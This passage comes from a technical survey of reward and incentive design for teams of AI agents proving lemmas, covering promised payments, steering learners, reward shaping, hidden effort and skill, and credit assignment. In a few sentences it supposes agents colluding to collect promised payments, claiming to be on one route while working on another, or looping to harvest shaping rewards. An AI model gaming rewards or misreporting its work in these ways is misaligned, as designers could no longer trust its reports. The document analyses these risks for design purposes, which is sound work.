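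The agents must also believe the promise. If an agent thinks there is a 99% chance that the designer will pay, the promise is worth 3.97 to it, which is less than the 4 it would earn by following its partner to B. A is then no longer dominant. A larger promise can keep A dominant even when the agent is less sure of payment. With a promise of 8, A remains dominant as long as the agent thinks payment is more likely than not.

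Too large a promise encourages collusion. If the designer promises 10, a pair that acts jointly does best by deliberately taking different routes, collecting the 10 and proving nothing. Any promise above 8 creates this opportunity, so a designer that faces both distrust and collusion should keep the promise between 4 and 8.

To set the promise, the designer must know that A is an equilibrium and have an upper limit on what agents can earn on B. If two agents on B actually earn 5 each, a promise of 4.01 is too small. The designer must also be able to see which route each agent is on. A proof checker shows which lemmas an agent has proved, but not which ones it is trying to prove, so an agent could claim to be on A while working on B.

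### The price of an outcome

The conditional promise is an instance of a general result. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) consider an interested party that can only promise payments that depend on what all the agents do. It cannot change the rules of the game, forbid any choice or fine anyone. The paper assumes only that no agent uses a dominated strategy, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A promise is a *k-implementation* if, under this assumption, the agents can only reach outcomes the party wants and the party pays at most $k$.

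For a single target outcome $z$, the lowest possible price is

$$k(z)=\sum_{i}\max_{x_i}\big[\,U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z_i,z_{-i})\,\big],$$

where $U_i(z_i,z_{-i})$ is what agent $i$ earns at the target, and $U_i(x_i,z_{-i})$ is what it would earn by switching to $x_i$ while the others stay. The price is therefore the sum of what each agent could gain by leaving the target alone. What an agent might gain in other situations doesn't matter, because the designer can cover those with promises that it never has to pay. It follows that the price is zero exactly when the target is an equilibrium.

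In the route game, the designer can get both agents onto A without giving out any extra reward. If the designer instead wanted one agent on each route, perhaps to find out early which is harder, the agent on A could gain 4 by switching and the agent on B could gain 3, so the designer would have to give out 7 in total. Getting both agents onto A would also require extra reward if the B lemmas were valuable on their own. If an agent could earn 5 from a B lemma while its partner stayed on A, both agents choosing A would no longer be an equilibrium, and the designer would have to give each agent 2.

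Monderer and Tennenholtz's own example uses promised payments to keep two agents apart. The agents choose between a fast service, worth 6 to an agent that has it to itself, and a slow one, worth 4. If both choose the same service, each gets half its value. The interested party promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast service, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast service is now dominant for agent 1 and the slow one for agent 2, so they choose different services and the party pays nothing. Similar promises could send specialised agents to different lemmas when a small difference in reward would otherwise make them all choose the same one.

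The result has limits for AI agents because Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the party knows the payoffs, sees every agent's action and has the agents' trust. When agents know something about their payoffs that the party doesn't, there may be no promise that works, however large the payment. In their counterexample, a payment would have to increase one action's attractiveness by at least 7 in one situation and reduce it by at least 1 in another, but the party cannot tell which situation the agent is in. A designer is in a similar position when an agent has privately discovered that A2 is very hard.

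A designer that would accept any of several outcomes might expect to pay less, but the calculation is no easier. Finding the lowest price for a set of outcomes is NP-hard even with only two agents, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases.

### Steering agents that learn

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that agents rule out dominated strategies from the start. Agents that learn by trial and error rule them out only gradually, and in the meantime the designer has to pay the rewards it promised. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) calculate how much this costs in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*.

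An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned over many rounds and what it would have earned by always playing the best strategy in hindsight. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many standard learning algorithms have this property, with total regret that grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Without intervention, such learners can settle into a bad equilibrium. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, they reach the good equilibrium only if they start close to it.

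Zhang and colleagues scale the game so that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In each round, an agent that plays its part in the target equilibrium receives a small flat bonus $\alpha$, plus the promised 1 if any other agent has deviated. The target action is therefore better by at least $\alpha$ whatever the others do. In the route game, where the highest payoff is 4, each agent on A would receive $4\alpha$, plus 4 if its partner was on B.

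A smaller $\alpha$ costs less once the agents have learned, but gives them a weaker reason to learn. Zhang and colleagues balance the two by setting $\alpha=\sqrt{4nR(T)/T}$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $R(T)$ is an upper limit on each agent's regret. Once $T$ is large enough that $\alpha$ is at most 1, the average payment to each agent per round is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{4nR(T)}{T}}.$$

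The same bound applies to the distance between the actual outcomes and the target. This distance is twice the share of rounds that miss the target.

For two agents with a regret of $\sqrt{T}$, the bound is 0.57 after 10,000 rounds and 0.057 after 100 million. In the units of the route game, the designer pays each agent at most 2.26 per round on average in the shorter run and 0.23 in the longer one. At most 28% of rounds miss the target in the shorter run, and 2.8% in the longer one. Zhang and colleagues did not try to tighten the constants in these limits. Convergence is slow, since halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds.

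The average payment shrinks, but the total may keep growing, and no fixed total budget is enough to steer every group of no-regret learners. The proof describes learners that stay in the unwanted equilibrium unless the designer offers enough to make leaving worthwhile. Each time the designer offers enough, they take the money, and when the budget runs out they return to the old equilibrium. They do this so rarely, compared with the number of rounds, that they still count as no-regret learners.

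Steering is harder when the agents make a series of moves and the designer sees only the moves they actually make. Monderer and Tennenholtz's promise depends on what happens when others deviate, but in a longer game the designer may not see what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the designer has to reward an agent in situations that seldom occur to encourage it to leave the bad equilibrium without also paying it in the good one. The rarer the situation, the larger the payment has to be. For any fixed limit on the payment per round, steering fails in some games. If the limit can rise with the number of rounds, steering is possible again, but halving the bound takes 256 times as many rounds.

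The designer must know the game, the target equilibrium and a limit on the agents' regret, but does not need to know which learning algorithm they use. In another version of the method, the designer works out the best equilibrium while steering the agents towards it. This version converges more slowly, and the designer has to see the agents' full strategies and recommend actions to them.

These results apply better to training than to a bounty market, because a training run can present the same choice many thousands of times, while each lemma in a market needs to be proved only once. They also don't cover a language model that only reads the payment rule in a prompt, unless its choices over many rounds happen to have low regret.

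### Shaping rewards and cycles

If a designer is careless with shaping rewards, agents may learn to make the same progress repeatedly. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

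Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ (each stage the work can be at) a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a reward, and moving back loses it again.

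If there is no discounting, so that $\gamma=1$, the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero. For a loop through three states they are

$$[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+[\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)]+[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_3)]=0.$$

Klassen (2016), in slides also called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example. An agent moves along a line of four positions. It receives a reward of $-1$ for each step and 100 for moving from the last position to the goal. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward, one step forward and one step back earn $3-1-1=1$, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than it would by reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 from each position to the next, the step back is penalised by an extra 3, and the round trip loses 2, the same as with no added reward.

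With discounting, the extra rewards over $N$ moves add up to

$$\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because all the terms in between cancel. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does, and in an endless run the other term fades to nothing. Every course of action therefore loses the same amount, and the best one remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, any other change to the rewards can make an agent learn the wrong behaviour in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment.

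The best policy is the same for any potential, even a badly wrong one, but a bad potential makes that policy take longer to find. To speed up learning, the designer needs a rough estimate of how promising each state is. The ideal potential is the state's value under the best play, but a designer who knew this value would already have solved the problem. A simpler option is to count completed sub-tasks. In a task Klassen describes, an agent must collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rises each time it collects the next flag.

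### A bonus for A1

These results create a problem for a designer trying to use shaping to favour a route. Suppose a single agent gains 10 for proving T, but loses 1 for proving A1, 6 for proving A2, and 2 each for proving B1 and B2. Without any added reward, it does best by taking route B. To favour route A, the designer considers a reward of 3 for A1, either as a plain bonus or as a potential of 3 that applies once the agent has proved A1 and drops to 0 when the run ends. The table shows the agent's total reward without discounting.

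| Lemmas proved before T | No extra reward | Plain bonus for A1 | Potential for A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| A1, B1 and B2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| B1 and B2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With the plain bonus, the agent proves A1, collects 3 and then switches to route B, so the designer has rewarded an easy lemma that the final proof doesn't use. With the potential, the agent gains 3 when it proves A1 and loses 3 when it proves T, whichever route it takes, so proving A1 and then switching is no longer worthwhile, but neither is route A.

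With discounting, the agent loses some of the early reward before it proves T. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, it gains 2.7 when it proves A1, loses 0.3 on each step in between and loses 3 when it proves T. After discounting, these amounts add up to zero however many steps it takes.

Potential-based shaping therefore cannot make a single agent prefer A if B is better for it. To do that, the designer has to change the goal, for example by adding more than 3 to the reward for a proof of T that uses both A1 and A2. The agent keeps this added reward, so it changes which route is best. The agent gets none of it for A1 alone, so it cannot collect the reward and then switch to B.

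The extra reward must be taken back even if the agent never proves T. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the potential must be zero in whatever state a run ends, even if it ends because time is up. In one of his examples, a run has two possible endings. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If these potentials are not set to zero, the agent learns to prefer the second ending for any discount factor above about 0.1. Similarly, if a run could end after A1 with the potential still at 3, an agent that expected to run out of time would prove A1 and stop.

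Repayment is easy to arrange with a training reward, because the reward can be negative, but it is harder with real money. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's model, for example, the interested party cannot make agents pay anything. A cash bounty for A1 is therefore a bonus that is never repaid, unless the operator leaves a deposit.

### Shaping with several learners

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. This is the multi-agent equivalent of leaving the best policy unchanged. The proof considers one agent at a time and holds the other agents' behaviour fixed. Shaping subtracts the same starting potential from that agent's return whatever it does, so its best responses stay the same.

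But shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) considers learners that keep a running estimate of the value of each action in each state, and shows that giving such a learner shaping rewards has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to its initial estimates. A single learner that explores enough eventually corrects those estimates, but two learning together may not, because each one's early choices affect what the other experiences. If both choose A often enough early on, each learns that A is the better reply to the other, and they keep choosing it.

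Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game. The first agent chooses between a safe option, which pays both agents 9, and a risky one. If it takes the risk, the agents receive 10 if they then pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Devlin and Kudenko did 100 training runs of 100,000 episodes each for every type of reward.

Without shaping, the agents learned the best equilibrium 72% of the time. They always learned it when the potential encouraged them to match, and never learned it when the potential encouraged them to mismatch. In the second case they settled on the safe option instead of mismatching, because mismatching was not an equilibrium and shaping cannot make it one. A plain bonus can. When Devlin and Kudenko gave the agents an extra 30 for reaching the mismatch, the agents learned to mismatch, since the bonus minus a penalty of 10 left them with 20, more than the 10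 they would get for matching.

The guarantee again depends on how each episode ends. Grześ uses the same game to show that mismatching becomes a new equilibrium if the episode ends at the mismatch while that state still has a large potential. With these payoffs and no discounting, a potential above 20 would be enough.

This is more encouraging than the single-agent result for a designer with two learning agents and two routes. If both agents on A is an equilibrium, a potential that rises with progress on A may lead them there without any lasting reward. If it isn't an equilibrium, shaping won't make it one. Even when it is, shaping doesn't guarantee that learning will reach it, whereas Zhang and colleagues' payments do. With several agents, a badly chosen potential may also lead permanently to a worse outcome instead of just slowing them down.

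The designer may want to revise the potential if A1 turns out to be less useful than it looked. The original proofs assume the potential stays fixed during training. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) addresses this limitation. According to Grześ, a changing potential is also safe under fairly mild conditions.

Language models raise a different problem, because they already have habits when the designer starts to reward them. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which keeps its writing fluent but also preserves its habits. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that produces one kind of answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The user values the usual answer at 1 and the rare one at 2. With these values as rewards and a moderate penalty,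 the model gives the rare answer only 23% of the time. Rewards of 0 and 3, which exaggerate the user's preference, raise this to 69%.

If the two answers were proofs by route B and route A, rewarding each proof at its true value would leave most proofs on route B. Adding a potential and fully deducting it later wouldn't help, since it would change the total reward for both answers by the same amount. Wang and colleagues find that the best rewards give the maximum to answers above a certain quality and nothing to answers below it. They cap the maximum because very large rewards encourage reward hacking. To find the cut-off, the designer needs the user's true values and a sample of the original model's answers. The analysis covers one model at a time, not several models responding to one another.

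### Credit and the direction of research

When many agents choose among many projects, even a reward equal to a project's true value can misdirect effort. *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2011) starts from two common complaints about science, that some questions and some researchers get more credit than they deserve. It shows that both kinds of unfairness can make a community more productive.

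For example, suppose two researchers each choose between project X, worth 10, and project Y, worth 7. Each has a 50% chance of succeeding at either project, independently of the other researcher. If only one researcher succeeds at a project, that researcher gets credit for its full value. If both succeed at the same project, they split the credit equally. When both choose X, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, so each expects 3.75 in credit. A researcher who switched to Y would expect only 3.5, so both stay on X. The expected value of their work is then 7.5, but it would be 8.5 if they chose different projects.

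One solution is to give too much credit for Y. If success at Y earns 8 instead of 7, a researcher who works on it alone expects 4, so one of the researchers moves to Y. The other solution is to give one researcher too much credit. If the better-known researcher gets all the credit whenever both succeed at the same project, the other expects only 2.5 from X and moves to Y. This second solution may be easier with AI agents than with people, because a designer can rank identical copies of a model in any order without treating anyone unfairly.

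Agents in the treasure-hunt game also herd, but they return to the remaining sub-tasks later. The researchers in this example choose only once, so nobody goes back to Y. To set the rewards, the designer must know the value of each project, the chance of success and the number of researchers, and even then the calculation can be hard. Banerjee and colleagues note that in a related game where agents have different abilities, there are always rewards that lead to the best result, but finding them is NP-hard.

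Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus reached a more pessimistic conclusion in their 2017 paper *The Direction of Innovation*. They argue that competition distorts the choice of research projects in two ways. Firms rush into easy projects to finish them before their rivals do, and they neglect projects whose benefits go mostly to others. The A lemmas have the second problem if they are valuable mainly for later theorems that other agents will prove.

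Racing can be a problem even when the designer rewards each route at its true value. Suppose either of two agents can prove T alone, and the first proof ends the project. Route A takes an agent four days on average and route B takes one. The designer values a proof by route A at 10 and a proof by route B at 7, and offers these amounts as rewards. If both agents are on A, each expects 5. An agent that switches to B has an 80% chance of finishing first, so it expects 5.6. If the other agent is already on B, an agent expects 2 from staying on A and 3.5 from switching to B. Both agents therefore choose B, even if the designer would prefer to wait the extra day and a half for a proof by route A.

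To make A dominant without raising its reward, the designer would have to offer less than 4 for a proof by route B, although the proof is worth 7. The right reward for B thus depends on the value and difficulty of A, which the designer may never learn if everyone works on B. Bryan and Lemus prove more generally that any policy that leads to the right projects must take account of inventions that nobody ends up making. Ordinary patents and prizes don't, and in some cases they are worse than having no policy at all. A designer of AI agents has an advantage because it can reward a few agents for trying route A first and use what they learn to set the rewards for the rest.

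## Theory of rewards when effort, skill or contribution is hidden

Most of the models so far assume that agents work with full effort once they have chosen a sub-task. In practice, the designer may not know how hard an agent tried, how skilled it is, or how much it contributed to a joint result. Economists call the problem of hidden effort *moral hazard* and the problem of hidden skill *adverse selection*. Both force the designer to offer a larger reward than is needed to compensate the agent for its work.

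### Hidden effort

Suppose an agent can attempt lemma A1 carelessly at no cost, or carefully at a cost of 1. Care raises the chance of a proof from 0.2 to 0.5. The designer sees only whether the proof checker accepts a proof, so it can offer a payment $w$ for success but not for care. The agent takes care only if

$$0.5w-1\ \ge\ 0.2w,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w\ \ge\ \frac{1}{0.5-0.2}\approx 3.33.$$

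At this payment, the designer spends 1.67 on average for effort that costs the agent 1. The agent keeps the remaining 0.67 because it could have earned that much without trying.

This surplus prevents some worthwhile work. If A1 is worth $V$ to the designer, care adds $0.3V$. A designer that could see effort would pay for care whenever $V$ was above 3.33, but one that sees only the result would pay only when $V$ was above 5.56. For a lemma worth 5, a designer that sees only the result does better to pay nothing and accept a careless attempt.

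The required payment also depends on how well the result indicates effort. If care raised the chance of success only from 0.4 to 0.5, the payment would have to be 10. A deposit removes the agent's surplus. If the agent forfeits 0.67 on failure and receives 2.67 on success, the gap is still 3.33, but the designer's average payment is exactly 1.

For an AI agent, effort is the computing time and tokens it uses, the number of approaches it tries and the checks it makes before submitting. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models effort as the use of such resources. The analogy with human effort is weak in some ways. A designer that runs its own agents can count their tokens, so resource use is hidden mainly when an outside operator runs them. It is harder to tell whether the tokens were used well, since a long passage of checking may be filler. A language model also doesn't pay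 for its own tokens, and the models that Belotti and colleagues tested were no more accurate when promised money. The calculation above therefore fits an operator, who saves money by choosing a cheaper model or stopping early, better than it fits the model.

### Teams that share a reward

Bengt Holmström's 1982 paper *Moral Hazard in Teams* shows that when agents divide everything they produce among themselves and nobody can observe individual effort, no division of the output gets them all to work as hard as would be best for the group.

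The main step of the proof is short. Let $y$ be the team's output and $s_i(y)$ the part that agent $i$ receives. The group does best if each agent keeps working until a little more effort would add no more to $y$ than it costs. An agent will go that far only if it receives everything its extra effort adds, so every agent needs $s_i'(y)=1$. But the parts must add up to the whole:

$$\sum_i s_i(y)=y\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_i s_i'(y)=1.$$

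With two or more agents, these requirements contradict each other, as in the earlier example of four agents that split 100 for a proof of T. Each agent would have received only a quarter of what its work added, so it stayed idle.

The designer can solve this problem by letting the payments add up to more or less than the output. If the designer pays each of the four agents the full 100 for a proof, an hour of work earns an agent 10 and costs it 4, so the agent works. The designer then pays 400 in total and has to recover most of it through an entry fee. Holmström's own solution is a group bonus that every agent receives, but only if the team reaches its target. If the team fails, someone outside it must keep the money, because the agents would prefer to share it among themselves.

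A training reward is only a number, so a designer can give every agent the full team reward instead of dividing it among them. Holmström's theorem is therefore not an obstacle in training, although shared rewards can still produce the lazy agents described earlier.

Even without a fixed budget, a team may settle into the wrong equilibrium. Suppose two agents work on T, and care again costs each of them 1. The chance of a proof is 0.9 if both take care, 0.3 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. A payment of 1.67 each makes care worthwhile for an agent whose partner is careful. If the partner is careless, care adds only 0.2 to the chance of a proof and is worthwhile only at a payment of at least 5. At 1.67 each, the agents may therefore both stay careless, since neither gains by changing alone.

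The designer could offer each agent slightly more than 5, for a total of about 10, but unequal rewards reduce the total to about 6.67. An agent promised just over 5 takes care whatever its partner does. Its partner can count on that, so it needs only a little over 1.67.

In *Monitoring Teams*, Halac, Kremer and Winter (2024) study a designer that chooses the rewards and decides which agents to monitor together. Each monitored group produces one signal of its joint performance. They prove that a designer that wants work to be the only equilibrium should always use all its monitoring capacity. This does not always hold if work only needs to be one of several equilibria. When agents prove separate lemmas, a proof checker can easily provide a signal for each agent, whereas a single test of finished software gives one signal for the whole team.

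### Measured and unmeasured work

A proof checker can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will be useful in later proofs. Suppose an agent has 12 hours to prove lemmas. A narrow version of a lemma takes 2 hours, and a general version that other proofs can reuse takes 3. The designer values a narrow lemma at 10 and a general one at 20, but gives the same reward $p$ for either. The designer has asked for general lemmas, and the agent's training inclines it to comply, as if each general lemma earned it an extra reward of 3.

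In 12 hours the agent can prove six narrow lemmas and earn $6p$, or four general ones for a total benefit of $4p+12$. It chooses the general lemmas when $p$, the payment per lemma, is below 6. At a payment of 5, the designer pays 20 for lemmas worth 80. At a payment of 10, it pays 60 for lemmas worth 60. The larger payment raises the number of lemmas proved from four to six but reduces the designer's net gain from 60 to zero.

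Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved a general version of this in their 1991 paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. When two tasks compete for an agent's attention, the harder one is to measure, the less pay should depend on performance in the other. In some cases a fixed wage with no bonus is best. They also recommend putting easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. A designer of AI agents can do this more easily than an employer, because the designer can run one copy of a model to find proofs for bounties and another to generalise them without a bounty.

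A weak reward helps only if the agent is somewhat inclined to do the unmeasured work anyway. If the extra 3 in the example were zero, any reward above zero would lead to narrow lemmas. The designer would then have to measure reusability, perhaps by giving a second reward whenever a later proof cites the lemma. This second reward arrives late and gives agents a reason to cite lemmas they don't need.

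### Hidden skill

An operator may know much better than the designer how likely its agent is to prove a lemma and how much computing the agent will use. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) analyses the case in which agents report these facts and the designer gives the task to at most one of them. The chosen agent then decides whether to make an effort, and the designer pays only if it succeeds.

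An agent with cost $c$ and chance of success $p$ will work if it is paid at least $c/p$ for a success. Bollini and colleagues show that the agent's incentives depend only on this ratio. An agent that spends 8 for an 80% chance and one that spends 1 for a 10% chance both need a payment of 10, although the designer would much rather have the first. The ratio is the average cost of a success, so it resembles the difficulty-based rewards in the treasure-hunt game.

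Suppose a lemma is worth 100, and an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent succeeds 80% of the time at a cost of 8, so its ratio of cost to success probability is 10. A weak agent succeeds 50% of the time at a cost of 20, so its ratio is 40. The table shows what the designer can earn from one such agent.

| What the designer does | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Offers 10, so that only a strong agent works | 36 |
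| Offers 40, so that either type works | 39 |
| Knows the type and offers exactly what it needs | 51 |

Offering 40 is slightly better, but the designer then overpays a strong agent by 30 because the agent's type is hidden. The best mechanism accounts for this overpayment when it ranks agents. A weak agent brings in $0.5\times(100-40)=30$ on average, but being ready to use one adds $0.8\times 30=24$ to the average payment to a strong one. With the two types equally likely, the weak type's adjusted value is $30-24=6$, compared with 72 for the strong type.

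Bollini and colleagues prove that the optimal way to assign a single task is to give it to the agent with the highest adjusted value, or to nobody if no adjusted value is above zero. The adjusted values sometimes need smoothing first, so that an agent can't improve its chances by reporting a higher ratio. The winner's payment can be the highest ratio it could have reported and still won, as in a second-price auction. Each agent then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

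Competition helps the designer here. With two agents of the kind above, the same rule gives an average profit of 55.5, compared with 39 for one agent and 61.5 for a designer that knew both agents' types. In the worst case, with $N$ agents and $K$ possible types for each, the designer is guaranteed only $1/(NK)$ of what it could earn if it knew the types. Bollini and colleagues construct cases that come within a constant factor of this limit. With ten agents and five types, for example, private information can cost the designer at least 84% of the profit.

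When there are several tasks, an agent may be strong at one and weak at another, so no single ranking of agent types works. There may also be no best mechanism. The proof uses two agents and two tasks, each worth 1. Nearly all agents are specialists that always complete task 1 at a cost of 0.25 and can't do task 2. One in a hundred has only a 10% chance of completing either task. The designer would like to give task 1 to a specialist, but an agent of the rare type would pretend to be one.

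To discourage this, the designer can occasionally give task 2 to an agent that admits to being the rare type, and pay it a very large amount for success. If the designer does this with a probability of one in 10,000, the payment has to be about 1,500 times the value of the task. Halving the probability and roughly doubling the payment keeps the agent honest and costs the designer slightly less, so there is always a better mechanism. The profit approaches about 0.75 but never reaches it. Ignoring task 2 altogether earns 0.743, so the designer would lose very little by doing that.

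For several tasks, Bollini and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes as close to the limit as the designer likes. It runs in reasonable time if the number of agents is small and fixed. If the designer caps the payments, finding the best mechanism becomes a standard linear optimisation problem.

The model leaves out much of what matters in a sub-task graph. It assigns each completed task its own value, so it can't represent lemma A1 being useless without A2. It assumes that agents' types are independent, but copies of one AI model tend to find the same lemmas hard. It also requires the designer to know how common each type is and each agent to know its own chance of success, which may be difficult to estimate for a lemma nobody has proved before.

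### Choosing the team size as well

The designer often chooses both the number of agents and their pay. In Ray's model, $n$ identical agents each choose an effort $e$ at a cost of $\tfrac12ce^2$. The designer sees only a noisy measure $y$ of their total effort and pays each agent a fixed amount plus a bonus, $a+by$. The noise has variance $G(n)\sigma^2$, which grows faster and faster as $n$ rises. Agents also dislike variable pay, and $r$ measures how strongly. Ray justifies applying this assumption to machines by arguing that a run of low rewards could exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down.

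If the team size is fixed and a unit of output is worth $q$, the best bonus is

$$b=\frac{q}{1+rc\,G(n)\,\sigma^2}.$$

The noisier the measure, the smaller the bonus. But a designer that can also choose the team size has another way to respond to noise, which is to use fewer agents. When the noise follows a power law, $G(n)=An^\gamma$ with $\gamma>1$, this absorbs the whole change, and the best bonus is

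$$b=q\left(1-\frac1\gamma\right),$$

whatever the noise, the cost of effort or the dislike of risk. With $\gamma=2$, each agent always gets half the value of a unit of output. If the noise variance becomes four times as large, the designer should halve the team and leave the bonus alone.

The bonus applies to the whole team's output, so the bonus alone would give a large team more than it produces. In Ray's equations, the fixed part $a$ is therefore negative when $\gamma=2$ and there are at least two agents. In effect, each agent pays the entry fee that Holmström's theorem requires.

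In Ray's model, the best bonus is constant only if the noise follows a power law and the agents are identical, although Ray states in the abstract, without these conditions, that the best incentives do not vary with circumstances. If the noise instead grows exponentially, as $A(e^n-1)$, the best bonus is 57% of the value of output when the best team has two agents and 80% when it has five. For all the noise functions in the model, the bonus still varies less than it would with a fixed team size.

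The result still holds when a supervising agent, which also receives a share of the team's output, spends resources to reduce the noise. The supervisor is most useful when the noise is moderate. If there is little noise, an automatic measure is good enough, and if there is a lot, motivating the supervisor requires too large a reward.

Ray's paper contains no experiment. Its model is more relevant to work scored by a judge model than to formal proof, because a proof checker adds almost no noise. Ray's model also treats output as a sum of efforts, so it can be used to choose how many agents to use but not how to divide them between routes.

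### Paying by contribution

The designer can try to reward each agent for what it added, instead of giving all the agents one shared reward. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, ask which rewards for individual learning agents produce a good result for the whole system. They argue that builders of artificial agents choose the agents' goals directly, so they don't need auctions and the other devices economists use to get honest reports. Their point holds for the training reward, but it holds less well for the dispositions a model learns from that reward, and it doesn't apply to agents that belong to outside operators.

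Wolpert and Tumer's work on such systems, which they called collectives, led to the *difference reward*. If $v(N)$ is the value that the whole team $N$ produces, agent $i$ receives

$$D_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}),$$

the team's value with the agent minus its value without it. The second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does. Any action that raises its own reward therefore raises the team's value by the same amount, as Holmström's efficient solution requires.

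The difference reward also removes noise from other agents' work. Suppose ten agents each add an independent amount to the total, with a standard deviation of 3. The team's reward then has a standard deviation of about 9.5, and for any one agent, most of that variation comes from the other nine. Each agent's difference reward has a standard deviation of 3, all of it due to its own work.

The drawback is that difference rewards rarely add up to the value of the result. In the earlier theorem example, the agents that proved A1 and A2 each got credit for the whole of T. If two agents prove the same lemma, neither gets any credit, because the team would still have had the lemma from the other agent.

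The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always divides exactly the value of the result. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time, in every possible order. Each agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it joins:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $S$ is the group already present and $n$ is the number of agents. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that divides the full value, treats interchangeable agents equally, gives nothing to an agent that never adds anything, and pays the sum of the separate rewards when two projects are combined.

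Suppose two agents both find lemma X, which is worth 12. Agent 1 adds 12 in the half of the orders where it joins first and nothing in the other half, so its Shapley value is 6. Agent 2's is also 6. Paying each agent 6 seems fairer than paying both nothing, but it gives them a worse incentive when they choose what to work on. The next table adds a lemma Y worth 4 and assumes that an agent proves whichever lemma it attempts.

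| Choices | Team value | Difference rewards | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attempt X | 12 | 0 and 0 | 6 and 6 |
| One attempts X, the other Y | 16 | 12 and 4 | 12 and 4 |
| Both attempt Y | 4 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

Under difference rewards, an agent that duplicates the other's work on X gains 4 by moving to Y, so the agents separate and the team proves both lemmas. Under Shapley values, the agent on Y gains 2 by moving to X, so both end up on X and nobody proves Y. The researchers in Kleinberg and Oren's model crowd onto the same project for the same reason, since they also split the credit for joint success.

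If T is worth 100 and four agents complete both routes to it, difference rewards again give each agent 0, while Shapley values give each agent 25. If the designer also values the reusable lemmas, so that a result with both A1 and A2 is worth 120, each agent on route A gets a difference reward of 20 and a Shapley value of 35. Each agent on route B still gets a difference reward of 0 and a Shapley value of 25.

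Difference rewards are therefore better for influencing what agents attempt, as long as the designer isn't dividing a fixed sum. Shapley values suit a fixed prize, or outside operators who would stop taking part if duplicated work earned nothing. They are also much harder to compute. For 20 agents, the formula needs the value of more than a million groups, compared with 21 for difference rewards. Designers usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of the possible orders in which agents could join the group.

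Both rules depend on results that never happened. To learn what the team would have produced without one agent, a designer has to rerun the work or estimate the answer. The designer also has to decide whether the other agents would have carried on as before or one of them would have taken over the absent agent's lemma.

### Credit in teams of language models

*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) estimates each agent's contribution in teams of language models that act in a fixed order and share one training reward. It builds on another of Wolpert and Tumer's rewards, the *aristocrat utility*, which compares the team's reward with the average reward across the actions the agent might have taken, rather than with the reward if the agent were removed. The other agents' actions stay the same.

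When agents act in sequence, later agents read what earlier ones wrote, so holding the later agents' actions fixed would miss part of an early agent's influence. COSAC therefore holds only the earlier actions fixed. An agent's credit is the team reward expected after its action minus the team reward expected just before it. An agent whose plan helps the next agent write better code gets credit for the improvement.

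The method fits a simple formula that predicts the team reward from the agents' actions, which avoids rerunning the whole task for every comparison. It samples alternative continuations from the models and scores them with the formula. This takes extra computation but no extra tests of finished work.

The simplest formula adds a separate term for each agent, so it fails when two contributions matter only in combination, as with A1 and A2. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this with a game in which two agents' reward depended on whether their choices matched in a certain way. With separate terms, the method learned more slowly than one that gave both agents the same credit. Adding terms for pairs of actions made it learn faster, but the number of terms grows quickly if larger groups of agents depend on one another.

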